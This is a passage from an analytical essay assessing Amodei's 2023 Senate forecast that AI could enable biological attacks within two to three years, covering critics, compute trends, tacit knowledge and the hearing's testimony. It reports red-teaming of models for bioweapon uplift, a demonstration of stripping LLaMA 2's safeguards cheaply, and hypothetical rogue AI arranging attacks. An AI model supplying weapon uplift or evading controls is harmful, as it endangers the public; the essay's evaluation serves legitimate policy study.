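The most detailed early criticism came from the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), which followed the citations about biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). That policy paper, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly. Its sources included Anthropic's blog post and Amodei's testimony.

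The blogger 1a3orn proposed two tests for claims of this kind. The "principle of substitution" calls for evidence that LLMs provide information people can't easily get elsewhere. The "blocker principle" calls for evidence that lacking this information is a significant obstacle to making biological weapons. If the main obstacle is obtaining materials or doing the laboratory work, a very knowledgeable model might add little to the danger. 1a3orn compared this to atomic bombs, where controlling refined uranium probably matters more than censoring physics textbooks.

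The blogger 1a3orn considered Anthropic's statements the best evidence in the paper's citations but objected that they rested on data "that no one outside of Anthropic can even see". This was an exaggeration, since Gryphon had done much of the testing and Anthropic had briefed officials, but the public could not see the data. 1a3orn also asked what "small" meant and how confident Anthropic was about the future. Other questions were whether the experts had spent another 150 hours looking for the same knowledge on the internet, and whether a bad actor with textbooks and journal subscriptions would still gain much from an LLM. 1a3orn accepted that the statements counted as some evidence but did not consider that "a sound basis of policy".

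The criticism applied to the people who cited Anthropic as well as to the company. 1a3orn quoted the policy paper's statement that red teaming of Claude 2 had "identified significant potential for biosecurity risk". Someone who read only that sentence would not guess that Anthropic considered the effects probably small at the time.

Several people defended all or part of the policy paper in the comments on *Propaganda or Science*. Some replied that 1a3orn had confused current models with future ones. The paper's argument concerned future models, and one commenter pointed to a footnote stating that the paper did not claim existing models were already too risky. 1a3orn conceded that the post should have paid more attention to the distinction, but thought the paper blurred it by discussing distant models when describing dangers and immediate steps when recommending policy.

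This reply helps Amodei up to a point. He too was worried about future models, so evidence that Claude 2 provided little uplift would not have refuted him. But he extrapolated his forecast from the models of 2023. If nobody had measured how much those models helped people, he had a trend in what models knew but could only guess how much that knowledge helped.

A commenter who worked at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, defended secrecy. The commenter wrote that researchers in the field often have evidence they think would be dangerous to share, and that outsiders can't understand their views without taking this into account. The commenter also admitted that when a researcher misinterprets a secret example, nobody else can point out the mistake.

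1a3orn agreed with most of this but thought an organisation that uses secret evidence to argue for new laws should meet a higher standard. It should be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning, evidence, funding and freedom from bias. It should also say what would prove it wrong and pay trusted opponents to work with it on the evidence.

In February 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out the principle of substitution more formally in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They defined "marginal risk" as the extra risk from openly released models compared with closed models or older technologies such as web search. The six steps of their framework are to identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, give evidence of marginal risk, consider how easily people could defend against any new risk, and state uncertainties and assumptions.

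Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. The biosecurity study, by Gopal and colleagues, lacked evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues did not assess Anthropic's research, and they stressed that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed.

Anthropic's public account would also fall short under their framework. The company worked out threat models but didn't publish them. It described some defences and stated some of its uncertainty. It gave a judgement of the marginal risk but no measurement. An unpublished appendix might have filled some of these gaps, but it could not have contained the comparison with a search engine, because Anthropic listed that as work still to do.

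Working with opponents, as 1a3orn suggested, would have let Anthropic have the rest checked without publishing the rubric. A sceptical biologist could have read the questions and scores in confidence, then said publicly whether they supported Anthropic's summary. Anthropic favoured something similar for future tests, writing that impartial third parties who can protect sensitive information should evaluate models for national security risks. Neither Anthropic's post nor Casagrande's statement mentions such a review of the 2023 study.

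## The extrapolation to 2025 and 2026

The red-teaming study concerned models that existed in 2023, and Anthropic thought the help they could give was probably small. To forecast serious danger by 2025 or 2026, Amodei also needed an argument about how fast models improve. It has five steps:

1. The computing power and algorithms behind AI models improve at known rates.
2. Models become more capable, fairly smoothly, as these inputs grow.
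3. Their answers about the missing steps in biology improve along with everything else.
4. Within two to three years, models can therefore supply all the missing steps.
5. Many more people could then carry out a large-scale biological attack.

Amodei gave figures only for the growth of the inputs, and the evidence gets weaker further down the list.

### Growth in computing power and algorithms

In his written testimony, Amodei proposed a rough measure of an AI system's "power or intelligence": the number of chips used to train it, multiplied by their speed and the effectiveness of the algorithms. He wrote that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, that their speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year, but he did not calculate the combined growth rate.

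| | Slowest case | Fastest case |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, per year | 2× | 5× |
| Chip speed, per year | 1.4× | 2× |
| Algorithms, per year | 2× | 2× |
| Combined, one year | about 6× | 20× |
| Combined, two years | about 30× | 400× |
| Combined, three years | about 180× | 8,000× |

These figures are increases in inputs, and increasing the inputs 400 times does not make a model 400 times as capable. Amodei told Patel that each tenfold increase lets a model capture somewhat more of the patterns in its training text. Measured in tenfold increases, the range in the table is narrower than it looks, from about one and a half in two years to about four in three years.

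Amodei didn't read these figures aloud, but Blumenthal had seen them. In his opening remarks, the senator listed chips, their speed, and algorithms as reasons the worst biological dangers might be less than two years away, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record.

The research group Epoch AI has since measured most of these rates. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Amodei's figures for the number and speed of chips together imply growth of between 2.8 and 10 times a year, so the measured rate is within his range. Part of the growth came from longer training runs, which he had left out.

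Progress in algorithms is much harder to measure. Researchers usually estimate how much less computing power a developer needs each year to reach the same performance. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the requirement halved about every eight months, or improved 2.8 times a year. By 2025 Amodei had raised his guess to about four times a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a far higher estimate for models that match what others have already achieved.

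In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho gave a best guess of tenfold a year. He thought the true figure was probably between twofold and 50-fold, and admitted that his answer might change from day to day.

If computing power grew fivefold a year and algorithms improved 2.8-fold, the combined inputs grew about 14-fold a year, or roughly 2,800-fold over three years. With Ho's guess for algorithms, the three-year growth is 125,000-fold, far above Amodei's fastest case. If Amodei got the inputs wrong, he probably underestimated them.

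Multiplying the rates may be a mistake, though. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100 times at small scales, and found that some of the most important improvements help mainly in large training runs. Amodei treated chips and algorithms as separate sources of growth. If the gains from algorithms depend on scale, a shortage of chips would slow those gains too.

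AI also improved in a way that wasn't part of the trend Amodei had extrapolated, although he could fairly count it as better algorithms. OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, arrived in September 2024. Since then the top score on Epoch AI's index of general capability has risen by 14 points a year, compared with six for models without reasoning.

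Amodei told the Senate that the factors behind progress were "not likely to slow down anytime soon". In an interview with Patel released two weeks later, he said that running out of data or computing power could stop it, though he wouldn't bet on either, and that "we could hit a wall tomorrow". Progress continued, and in a 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there", which is a large margin for a forecast of two to three years.

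Fast progress in algorithms also makes the condition about safeguards harder to meet. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls tenfold every year, someone could match a $100 million model for $100,000 three years later. Ho concluded that soon after the best models can help novices develop biological weapons, novices will have enough computing power to train such models themselves. They would still need the data and expertise, but no company's filters would stop them.

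### From better models to better biology

Amodei told the senators that AI progress was "predictable". He explained to Patel that researchers could predict a statistical average of how well a model guesses the next word in a text, sometimes to several significant figures. "But specific abilities are actually very hard to predict," he said, comparing the problem to forecasting the weather on a particular day.

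Amodei's extrapolation was less straightforward than he made it sound in his testimony, because he could not use growth rates for chips or algorithms to predict when AI would gain the specific ability to supply the missing steps in a weapons pathway.

Amodei had other reasons to expect it soon. Earlier model versions had done worse on the same questions, and he saw no subject in which models weren't improving. Mathematics and programming had been weak spots, but the models of 2023 had begun to learn them, and he suspected that "the rising tide will lift all the boats". He also thought biology suited LLMs because discoveries in it depend on knowledge of a great many facts, which the models already had. He thought they were "on the cusp" of being able to put those facts together.

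The test on earlier versions is the best of these reasons because it used questions about the danger itself. But it covered at most a year of progress, which is a short period for projecting two or three more years. The projection has still held up for written answers. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that Claude went from below expert level to well above it within a year on a virology troubleshooting test.

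### Why small gains in reliability can matter suddenly

Gradual improvement in a model's answers could still cause a sudden increase in danger, because a weapons project has many steps and failure at any one may end it. The table applies the earlier arithmetic about ten pieces of information to a made-up project with ten steps and adds a second try at each step. It again treats the steps as independent. The figures are not estimates for any real project.

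| Chance of success at each step | Whole project, one try per step | Whole project, two tries per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 6% |
| 70% | 3% | 39% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.9% |

With one try per step, improving the success rate at each step from 50% to 70% makes almost no practical difference, while improving it from 70% to 90% raises the chance of completing the whole project from 3% to 35%. Someone who judged models only by whether the whole project worked would see almost no progress for a long time and then a steep rise. This is a good reason to examine the individual steps, as Gryphon did.

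When Patel described a model going from one right answer in 100 to one in ten, Amodei replied that he had seen many skills emerge this way, including arithmetic in GPT-3. "This is unfortunately not one that I'm excited about," he said, "but I believe it's happening." However, arithmetic is a single skill that a model exercises by itself, while a biological attack would also depend on a person.

People can check their work and repeat a step, so the one-try column is misleading. If they always notice a failure and have the resources to try again, the danger arrives sooner, as the last column shows. But a novice may not notice a failure until several steps later, and each repetition takes time and materials. Checking and repeating would also help someone who had only books and a search engine, so the model might add less.

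Real steps also differ in difficulty. If nine of the ten have a 99% chance of success and the tenth has a 5% chance, the project succeeds less than 5% of the time. A model could then score very well on average and still be of little use to an attacker. Many of Amodei's critics believe that written advice doesn't help much with the hardest steps.

### Tacit knowledge

In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that people learn laboratory skills from hands-on mentorship, and that reading the entire internet is no substitute. Delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and the senses, and living material is sensitive to handling and often behaves unpredictably. On this view, more computing power won't give models these skills, because the skills aren't in the text they learn from.

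Amodei accepted part of this objection in 2023, when he told Patel that models "certainly don't learn how to actually move around in the world". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he answered that a model could guide a person who does the physical work. He worried that a model could lead someone of average ability through a long process and help correct mistakes along the way, much as technical support helps people fix computers.

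The comparison is a little generous, because a computer user can read out an error message, while a beginner in a laboratory may not know which detail of a failed experiment to report.

The idea that technology can erode tacit knowledge predates chatbots. Revill and Jefferson argued that information and communications technology had already partly eroded some aspects of it. For example, a video can show a movement that a written protocol leaves out.

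Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, attacked the objection more directly in October 2026 in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They complain that people use "tacit knowledge" for very different things: expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't, muscle memory, and know-how spread across a team. Amodei's example, diagnosing a failed procedure, is mostly judgement that an expert could write down, so a model could plausibly learn it from text.

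Jia and colleagues estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, they estimate, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They accept that the need for expert judgement is a barrier for novices, but they think the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational skills.

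Jia and colleagues argue that ordinary people can acquire those skills, citing the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, a biological engineering competition, each year. But most of those students had teachers, equipped laboratories and no reason to hide what they were doing. The argument depends mostly on the claim about the simplest path, which specialists can't fully defend in public without describing that path.

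Some evidence also suggests that the models' mistakes caused some of the failures blamed on inexperience. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models' wrong advice helped explain novices' failures in a 2025 laboratory trial. Better models could remove that part of the barrier.

The objection is strongest for a complete beginner working alone and much weaker for someone who has laboratory training and lacks only knowledge of a particular speciality. Someone with that training could also contribute to an attack of the kind Amodei described.

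### Materials and intent

Amodei responded in January 2026 to the objection that an attacker would also need materials. He said American law did not require companies that make custom genetic material to screen orders for pathogens, and cited an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing a sequence from a dangerous pathogen. Anthropic had said in 2025 that cheaper DNA synthesis, standard kits and easily available equipment were lowering material barriers.

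If materials are becoming easier to get, then safety depends more on would-be attackers lacking expertise, and it matters more whether AI can supply it. But governments could make materials harder to get again by making screening compulsory. Amodei supports this in addition to safeguards on AI models.

He thought the best objection, which sceptics rarely raised, was that violent people might not use biological weapons even if AI enabled them to make one. Someone able to make one today probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, and so rarely wants to kill large numbers of people. Amodei feared that AI would give the same ability to violent people who lack the discipline to acquire it themselves. But a biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't suit the military-style fantasies that many violent people have.

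Amodei called this "very flimsy protection" because ideological terrorists are often willing to spend a great deal of time and effort, as the September 11 hijackers did, and the motive "only has to materialize once". Intent matters for estimating how many attacks to expect, but it does not count against the written forecast, which concerned technical capability.

Amodei also wrote that most objections came from failing to appreciate how fast AI was improving. That is a good answer to people who judged the danger by the information chatbots could provide in 2023, but not to doubts about laboratory skill, materials and intent, which don't automatically change when developers use more computing power.

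### The GPT-2 comparison

In 2019 Amodei helped announce the decision to hold back GPT-2, a precaution that turned out to be premature. When Patel raised it, Amodei compared the decision to the Asilomar conference of the 1970s, where scientists discussed the risks of combining DNA from different organisms before anyone knew how serious those risks were. He wondered whether it was possible to convey "any message more complicated than this thing right here is dangerous".

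The episode is a reason to be careful with warnings from AI companies. But OpenAI was worried about a model it had already built, whereas Amodei's 2023 warning was mainly about later models and came with a date, so people can check it once that date passes.

He told Patel that he was now "well calibrated", but a couple of forecasts are too few to establish that. Earlier in the interview he had been more modest, saying he had "been wrong about most things" but that being right about 10% of them was enough to stand out.

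The same day, Amodei also said that in two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. This prediction is easier to check, and models reached that level within the period. His record on the general pace of AI is therefore better than the GPT-2 episode alone would suggest.

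## What Bengio, Russell and the senators said

Amodei's forecast would have been more convincing if other experts had reached it independently. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who testified beside him, shared much of his alarm about AI and wanted strict laws, but neither presented his own evidence about biological attacks or said when AI might make them easier. The senators didn't dispute the forecast, and most of them spent their time on other subjects.

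### Bengio's case

Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his research on neural networks. He told the subcommittee that systems like ChatGPT had surprised him. He used to think human-level AI, meaning systems at least as good as people at most cognitive tasks, was between a few decades and a century away. He now thought it could arrive in a few years to a couple of decades. The early end of that range worried him most, because governments would probably need more than five years to prepare.

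This estimate doesn't support Amodei's two to three years, because it was for human-level AI and his was for AI that could supply the missing steps in making a biological weapon. An AI model could supply those steps long before it matched people at most tasks, so someone could accept Amodei's date and still think human-level AI was decades away.

Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, named four factors that governments could influence to prevent serious harm:

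- **Access:** who can use or modify powerful AI, and under what rules. Few people may fly passenger jets, for example, and they have to earn that trust.
- **Alignment:** whether an AI system acts as its operators intend and in line with society's values.
- **Intellectual power:** how capable the system is, which depends on its algorithms, computing power and data.
- **Scope of action:** how much the system can affect. An AI system that controls weapons can do more damage than one that controls a building's heating.

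Who has access to an AI system matters most for the danger Amodei described. Bengio explained that a system's goals are separate from its competence, much as the terms of a contract are separate from the contractor's skill. A malicious user can therefore give a competent system a harmful goal just by changing the instructions. Making the system more obedient doesn't help, because the harmful goal comes from the user.

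On biology, Bengio expected current and future AI systems to "lower the barrier to entry" for research that can be used for good or harm, so that many more non-experts could do dangerous things. This is close to Amodei's claim, but Bengio gave no date and did not discuss missing steps. He also described a more extreme future case where an autonomous AI system arranges an attack by buying what it needs and hiring people who may not realise what they are helping with.

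Bengio wanted licences for companies and people with access to highly capable systems, registration of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and independent audits. He also wanted criminal law to restrict or prohibit systems with dangerous capabilities. Two of his other proposals were more directly relevant to biological attacks. He suggested screening requests to powerful AI systems for signs of terrorism, and restricting how biotechnology companies share sensitive data and create modified organisms. The second measure could help even against an attacker who used no AI.

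Bengio thought some people would break any rules, so he also asked for research on countermeasures against them and against "rogue AI", meaning systems that escape human control. Several secure laboratories in different countries would do the work under multilateral oversight, and some of it would be classified. He wanted non-profit organisations to run the laboratories so that commercial aims wouldn't interfere with defence. When Blumenthal asked about the details, Bengio suggested starting with the G7 or the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. He didn't want one democracy to do the work alone, in case it stopped being a democracy.

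### Russell's case

Russell asked for a new federal agency and for the power to force dangerous AI systems off the market. He also wanted a kill switch that companies would have to activate if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. Companies would have to recall systems that broke the rules, and his examples of violations ranged from defaming real people to helping terrorists build biological weapons.

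In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) argued that Congress could not keep up with AI by passing individual laws. The European Union had to add a new section on LLMs to its AI Act because the drafters hadn't anticipated them. He said an agency could write rules faster and would bring expertise into the government. He also responded to people who thought AI was impossible to regulate, pointing out that there were far more regulations for sandwiches than for AI.

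Russell also saw the recall rule as a way to direct money to safety research. He had seen estimates that about $10 billion a month was going into companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines that match or exceed people in every relevant respect. No government agency could spend that much on safety. But a company that had to withdraw its product until it could show that the violation would never happen again might go out of business, so companies would have a strong reason to pay for the research themselves.

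A recall comes after something has gone wrong, which may be acceptable for defamation but could be too late for a biological weapon. It also can't retrieve copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Russell also supported testing by outsiders and wrote that providers should have to show that their systems meet safety criteria before selling them.

Russell's standard for biology was stricter than anything Amodei proposed. He wrote that systems that provide guidance on developing biological or chemical weapons "cannot be allowed to remain in the market". Read literally, that rule could have removed GPT-4 from sale in 2023, judging by the MIT classroom exercise. It would be fairly easy to enforce because nobody would have to measure uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what people could already do. For the same reason, it could ban a model for repeating information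 already available in a library.

Russell also had less faith in the safeguards of the time. Developers were training models on people's rankings of their answers, and he wrote that this had made help with biological weapons less frequent but had not eliminated it. Anthropic's constitutional AI relied partly on the model's own rankings, and he saw no guarantee that these were as good as people's. He compared both methods to nuclear reactors that "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently". Amodei's written forecast applied only if "appropriate" safeguards were missing, and according to Russell, nobody yet knew how to build them.

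Russell came closest to disputing Amodei's extrapolation. He thought more data and computing power were unlikely to produce AGI by themselves, and he cited reports that developers were running out of high-quality text. He also wrote that LLMs had difficulty with complex plans because they had no lasting memory and could not deliberate at length before answering. But he was writing about AGI, which Amodei's forecast didn't require. He also warned against complacency because many research groups were working on such weaknesses, and developers have since overcome much of the deliberation problem with reasoning models.

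He illustrated the warning with a story from 1933. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, gave a speech in which he dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilard read about the speech, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Blumenthal repeated Rutherford's remark at the hearing. The story is a good reason to prepare for surprises, but it could be told about almost any technology and doesn't help predict when this one will arrive.

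### Their evidence on biology

Both professors relied on the same two papers about the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry. In the first, from 2022, Urbina and colleagues found that a drug-discovery system could propose toxic chemicals instead. That system was not an LLM, and the researchers only predicted that the chemicals would be toxic. Their result has little bearing on whether a chatbot could supply the missing steps in a biological attack.

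The second was the MIT exercise, which Bengio summarised as non-experts coaxing GPT-4 into giving advice on designing pandemic-grade pathogens. Russell called it an experiment and quoted its conclusions at length. Neither mentioned the limits that Soice and colleagues had acknowledged. Bengio also linked to the June paper that had left open whether the LLMs of the day taught such subjects better than search engines did, but he didn't mention that doubt.

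Neither Bengio nor Russell offered independent evidence for Amodei's forecast, and neither said he had seen Anthropic's results. In *My testimony in front of the U.S. Senate*, a blog post from the day of the hearing, Bengio wrote that "concerns have been raised" about AI and novel bioweapons, which is how someone reports other people's worries. Both men were computer scientists, so their opinions are good evidence that AI was improving quickly and that experts found the pace hard to predict, but much weaker evidence about what prevents people from making biological weapons.

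Bengio said "I completely agree" right after Amodei told Blumenthal that the biological risks were likely to come in two to three years, but this is weak evidence that he endorsed Amodei's date. Amodei's answer was mostly about the need to measure risks, and Bengio went straight on to say that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the timeline for rogue AI.

### Blumenthal and AI acting "on its own"

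Blumenthal took up Amodei's biological forecast more readily than any other senator, but he attributed it to several witnesses and cited only the early end of its range. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he told the witnesses in his opening remarks that "a number of you" had put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and that the time might be shorter. Only Amodei had given a date for those dangers, and his estimate was two to three years.

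He did something similar in his second round of questions, when he said he thought all three witnesses agreed that superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years away. Bengio thought that was possible but that it might take decades. Russell thought AGI still required several conceptual breakthroughs, and that their timing was very hard to predict.

Blumenthal then said that superhuman AI made him think of a system that could "on its own, develop a pandemic virus". He said it might also decide that Joe Biden shouldn't be the next president, or that someone should contaminate Washington's water supply.

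Amodei's testimony raised a different danger. He was worried about a person who decides to attack and does the physical work, with an AI model supplying knowledge the person lacks. In Blumenthal's version, the AI system forms the aim and makes the plan. It would need to pursue that aim for a long time without human direction and find a way to get materials and laboratory work done. An experiment in which a chatbot helped novices could support Amodei's concern, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether an AI system would ever set out to make a virus.

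The two dangers also call for different defences. Refusal training and account bans can reduce misuse, but they do little to stop a system that acts against its own developer, which is why Russell proposed a kill switch.

Bengio's written example of an AI system arranging an attack shows that human misuse and autonomous AI action can overlap, because a terrorist could give an autonomous system the goal and let it arrange the attack. But that would require far more capable AI than Amodei's forecast did.

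In his answer, Amodei gave an earlier date for biological risks than for risks from autonomous models, but he did not explain that Anthropic's study was about AI helping human attackers.

Bengio's answer was mainly about rogue AI. He said he had calculated that the right regulation could make it perhaps 100 times less likely, but he did not show the calculations, and their basis is unclear. He added that regulation would not stop bad actors who ignore the rules, so he wanted research on countermeasures.

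Russell preferred mathematical guarantees of safety to best efforts. He said that the designer of a nuclear power plant once had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and that the standard had since risen to once in 10 million years. Researchers were only beginning to understand AI systems well enough to make such calculations.

The day after the hearing, Blumenthal's office published an account titled *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*. It quotes Blumenthal's line about a virus and presents Amodei's answer as a comment on preventing "truly autonomous models". It leaves out Amodei's forecast, including his warning about people using AI to carry out biological attacks and the date he gave.

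### Hawley on Google, Taiwan and Kenya

Hawley questioned Amodei harder than anyone else did, but mostly about who would profit from AI. He said his priorities were workers, children, consumers and national security, and that he had no interest in companies' profits. His nightmare was that two or three corporations would control AI and become governments unto themselves.

That was why he asked about Google's stake in Anthropic. He worried that Google might build Claude into its search engine and use it to hold people's attention and sell them things. Amodei said this wasn't happening but that he couldn't speak for the future. He described the relationship as mainly about hardware, since Google's investment had come with a commitment to spend money on cloud computing.

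Amodei also said that Anthropic trained Claude not to produce misinformation. Hawley replied, "do you tell it not to help massive companies make a profit?" He thought that what counted as ethical would depend on who controlled the technology. Hawley did not extend this objection to biological safeguards, but it applies to them too when the company selling a model decides whether the model is safe enough.

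In his second round of questions, Hawley asked where companies made most AI chips and what would happen if China invaded Taiwan. Amodei said that a very large fraction of the chips passed through Taiwan at some stage. Russell said the United States would be in "a huge amount of trouble" if China invaded the next day.

Amodei used his forecast to argue for moving chip production to the United States faster. He said the "very scary applications" might be two to three years away, while moving the factories looked likely to take five to seven. This argument relates only indirectly to biology, since a factory in Arizona would not prevent an attack, but it fits his wider case for securing the supply chain.

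Hawley then turned to the previous day's *Wall Street Journal* article about contractors in Kenya. They had screened descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for ChatGPT and were paid an average of between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour. OpenAI had said it thought they were getting more than $12 an hour. Amodei replied that constitutional AI needed much less of this work because one copy of a model helps train another. He said he believed that more than 75% of the workers at Anthropic's contractors were in the United States and Canada.

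Near the end, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do right away. Russell repeated his requests for an agency and for removing dangerous systems from the market. Bengio wanted as much money to go into safety as into making AI more capable. Amodei asked for testing, and in the same answer he gave the years 2025 and 2026, with some chance of 2024.

It was the most specific warning of the afternoon. Hawley thanked the witnesses, called their answers "really helpful", and asked whether AI companies should pay people for their personal data. The next day, his office published *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which mentioned the large technology companies, supply chains and jobs moving overseas, but not biology.

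### Klobuchar, Blackburn and Ossoff

Amy Klobuchar chaired the Senate Rules Committee, which was working on bills about AI in elections. She was worried about fake videos of politicians and thought a small label at the end would not be enough. Russell suggested a big red frame around any machine-generated image. Klobuchar also asked about criminals who imitate a grandchild's voice to get money from a grandparent. Amodei said this was already illegal but that he would support stronger protections.

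Klobuchar wanted social media companies to share data with outside researchers. Russell said he had spent three years negotiating access with one large platform, which backed out at the end. Bengio added that many academics are good judges of what a company is doing because they have no commercial ties and have reputations to protect. He could have made the same argument for letting outsiders check Anthropic's study, but neither he nor anyone else did.

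Marsha Blackburn said that the people who built social media had not intended to harm children, but that it had harmed them because Congress had not set rules in time. When she asked whether the AI industry was mature enough to regulate itself, Russell said, "No." Blackburn also wanted to protect people's privacy and the incomes of musicians in her home state, Tennessee. She said that the country singer Martina McBride had to refresh a Spotify playlist 13 times before a song by a woman appeared.

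Neither Klobuchar nor Blackburn mentioned biological weapons. The record contains no remarks by Jon Ossoff, whose question in May had led Sam Altman to propose a legal threshold based on biological capability.

### Testers and incident reports

Blumenthal returned to biology when he asked who should test AI models. He and Amodei had discussed Anthropic's testing before the hearing. Blumenthal said Anthropic had used biosecurity experts over many months, while another company, as he recalled Amodei telling him, had "basically used graduate students". He asked whether the law should require testers to have particular qualifications.

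Amodei declined to criticise the other company and said everyone was still working out how to do this. He agreed that testers needed expertise and warned that a test could seem reliable without being so, even when the people running it had good intentions. He compared regulators to people inspecting aircraft a few years after the invention of flying, who would need to change their checks as they learned what made planes crash.

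Blumenthal was right that experts are better judges of whether a model's answers are correct and dangerous. But testing experts does not show how much a model would help the people Amodei was worried about. Graduate students might be quite suitable participants in an experiment that measures this uplift, even if they would be poor judges in a red-teaming exercise. Nobody at the hearing distinguished between judging a model's answers and participating in such an experiment.

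He also asked about reporting accidents. The Federal Aviation Administration collects reports of aircraft failures, but an AI company that discovered something alarming had no duty to tell anyone and nowhere to report it. All three witnesses supported a reporting requirement. Amodei said many areas of regulation involved important trade-offs with innovation, but he didn't think this was one of them. Russell pointed out that the government would need such reports before it could order a recall.

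The agreement did not address the risk that publishing dangerous biological findings could help someone cause harm. A public report of a plane crash doesn't help anyone crash another plane, but Anthropic was keeping its biological results private because it considered the details too sensitive. Blumenthal complained that companies could leave dangerous discoveries "entirely undisclosed", but he did not ask Amodei who should be allowed to see Anthropic's results.

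### Open-weight models and LLaMA

The last subject was open-weight models, especially LLaMA, an LLM that Meta had released in February 2023 and that soon leaked to the public. Blumenthal and Hawley had written to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in June. They began the letter (Office of Senator Hawley, 2023) by listing spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations, harassment and "other wrongdoing and harms" as possible misuses. The list did not name biological weapons.

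At the hearing, Blumenthal said Meta had given little consideration to risk in the first version of LLaMA. He said it had documented its safety work better for the second, but he suspected that business decisions were driving its agenda. He acknowledged that open models were valuable for research. He also knew of a group that had adapted Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to make sexual images without people's consent.

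Bengio said he had been "a staunch advocate of open source" for his whole career and still thought it was good for science. He made an exception for the small minority of software that could be dangerous. As models improved, he said, people would be able to misuse them without much expertise in bioweapons or much computing power. Earlier in the hearing, he had explained that training a large model might cost $100 million, while adapting a finished one to a harmful task could be very cheap.

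He wanted the government to define which models were dangerous and to update the definition as the technology changed, because he suspected that each company that had made promises to the White House had its own interpretation. He also wanted universities to set up ethics boards for AI research like those in medicine, since a rich bad actor could use academic code to train something dangerous.

Amodei saw room for small and medium-sized open models, but he challenged supporters of releasing larger ones to find a way to make safeguards harder to remove. He also disliked the term "open source" for these models because it suggests small developers sharing code, while the models that worried him came from large companies that could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

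Russell was more concerned with who should pay for the damage. He said that a company that sold enriched uranium in supermarkets would still be liable if a customer made a bomb, even if the packet carried a warning.

Meta had no witness at the hearing, so the subcommittee heard only one side. Mark Zuckerberg gave the other side seven weeks later at a private forum organised by Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader. In his prepared text, *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), he agreed that Congress should "engage with AI to support innovation and safeguards".

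In the closed-door discussion, the technology critic Tristan Harris said his team had removed the safety controls from LLaMA 2 with $800 and a few hours of work, according to the Press Herald. He said the model had then given instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information on the internet.

Harris's demonstration supports Amodei's point that a developer loses control of an open-weight model. It is weaker evidence of uplift because, as Zuckerberg's reply pointed out, the information may already be online, which red teaming often fails to rule out. But his reply doesn't settle whether models provide uplift either, because Amodei's forecast was about knowledge that people could not find on the internet.

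### Questions nobody asked

No senator at the July hearing raised Zuckerberg's objection or otherwise challenged the biological evidence. Nobody asked Amodei how he knew that the missing steps could not be found on Google, how often Claude had been right, or whether the experts had compared it with a search engine. Blumenthal praised the witnesses' written testimony as "objective, fact-based views" before any of them spoke.

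The senators' silence doesn't show that they had examined the evidence and found it sound. Each had seven minutes per round and many other concerns. The choice of witnesses also made a challenge less likely. Two months earlier, all three had signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and none was a biologist or an expert on weapons programmes.

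The subcommittee heard a more sceptical witness at its next hearing on AI, on 12 September. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, called uncontrollable AGI "science fiction, not reality", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. He was responding to Blumenthal's fear of AI acting on its own and did not address Amodei's concern about people misusing it.

The public record contains no follow-up on the biological study. Blumenthal kept the record open for two weeks after the hearing so that senators could send questions, and he said he might have some himself. The Senate Judiciary Committee published the printed record in 2024, and its contents page lists only the three prepared statements and the newspaper article about Kenya. The committee's web page for the hearing has no written answers. For the September hearing, the committee printed written answers from all three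 witnesses. Senators may have sent Amodei questions after the July hearing that went unanswered or that the committee never published.

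## Press coverage and doubts about motive

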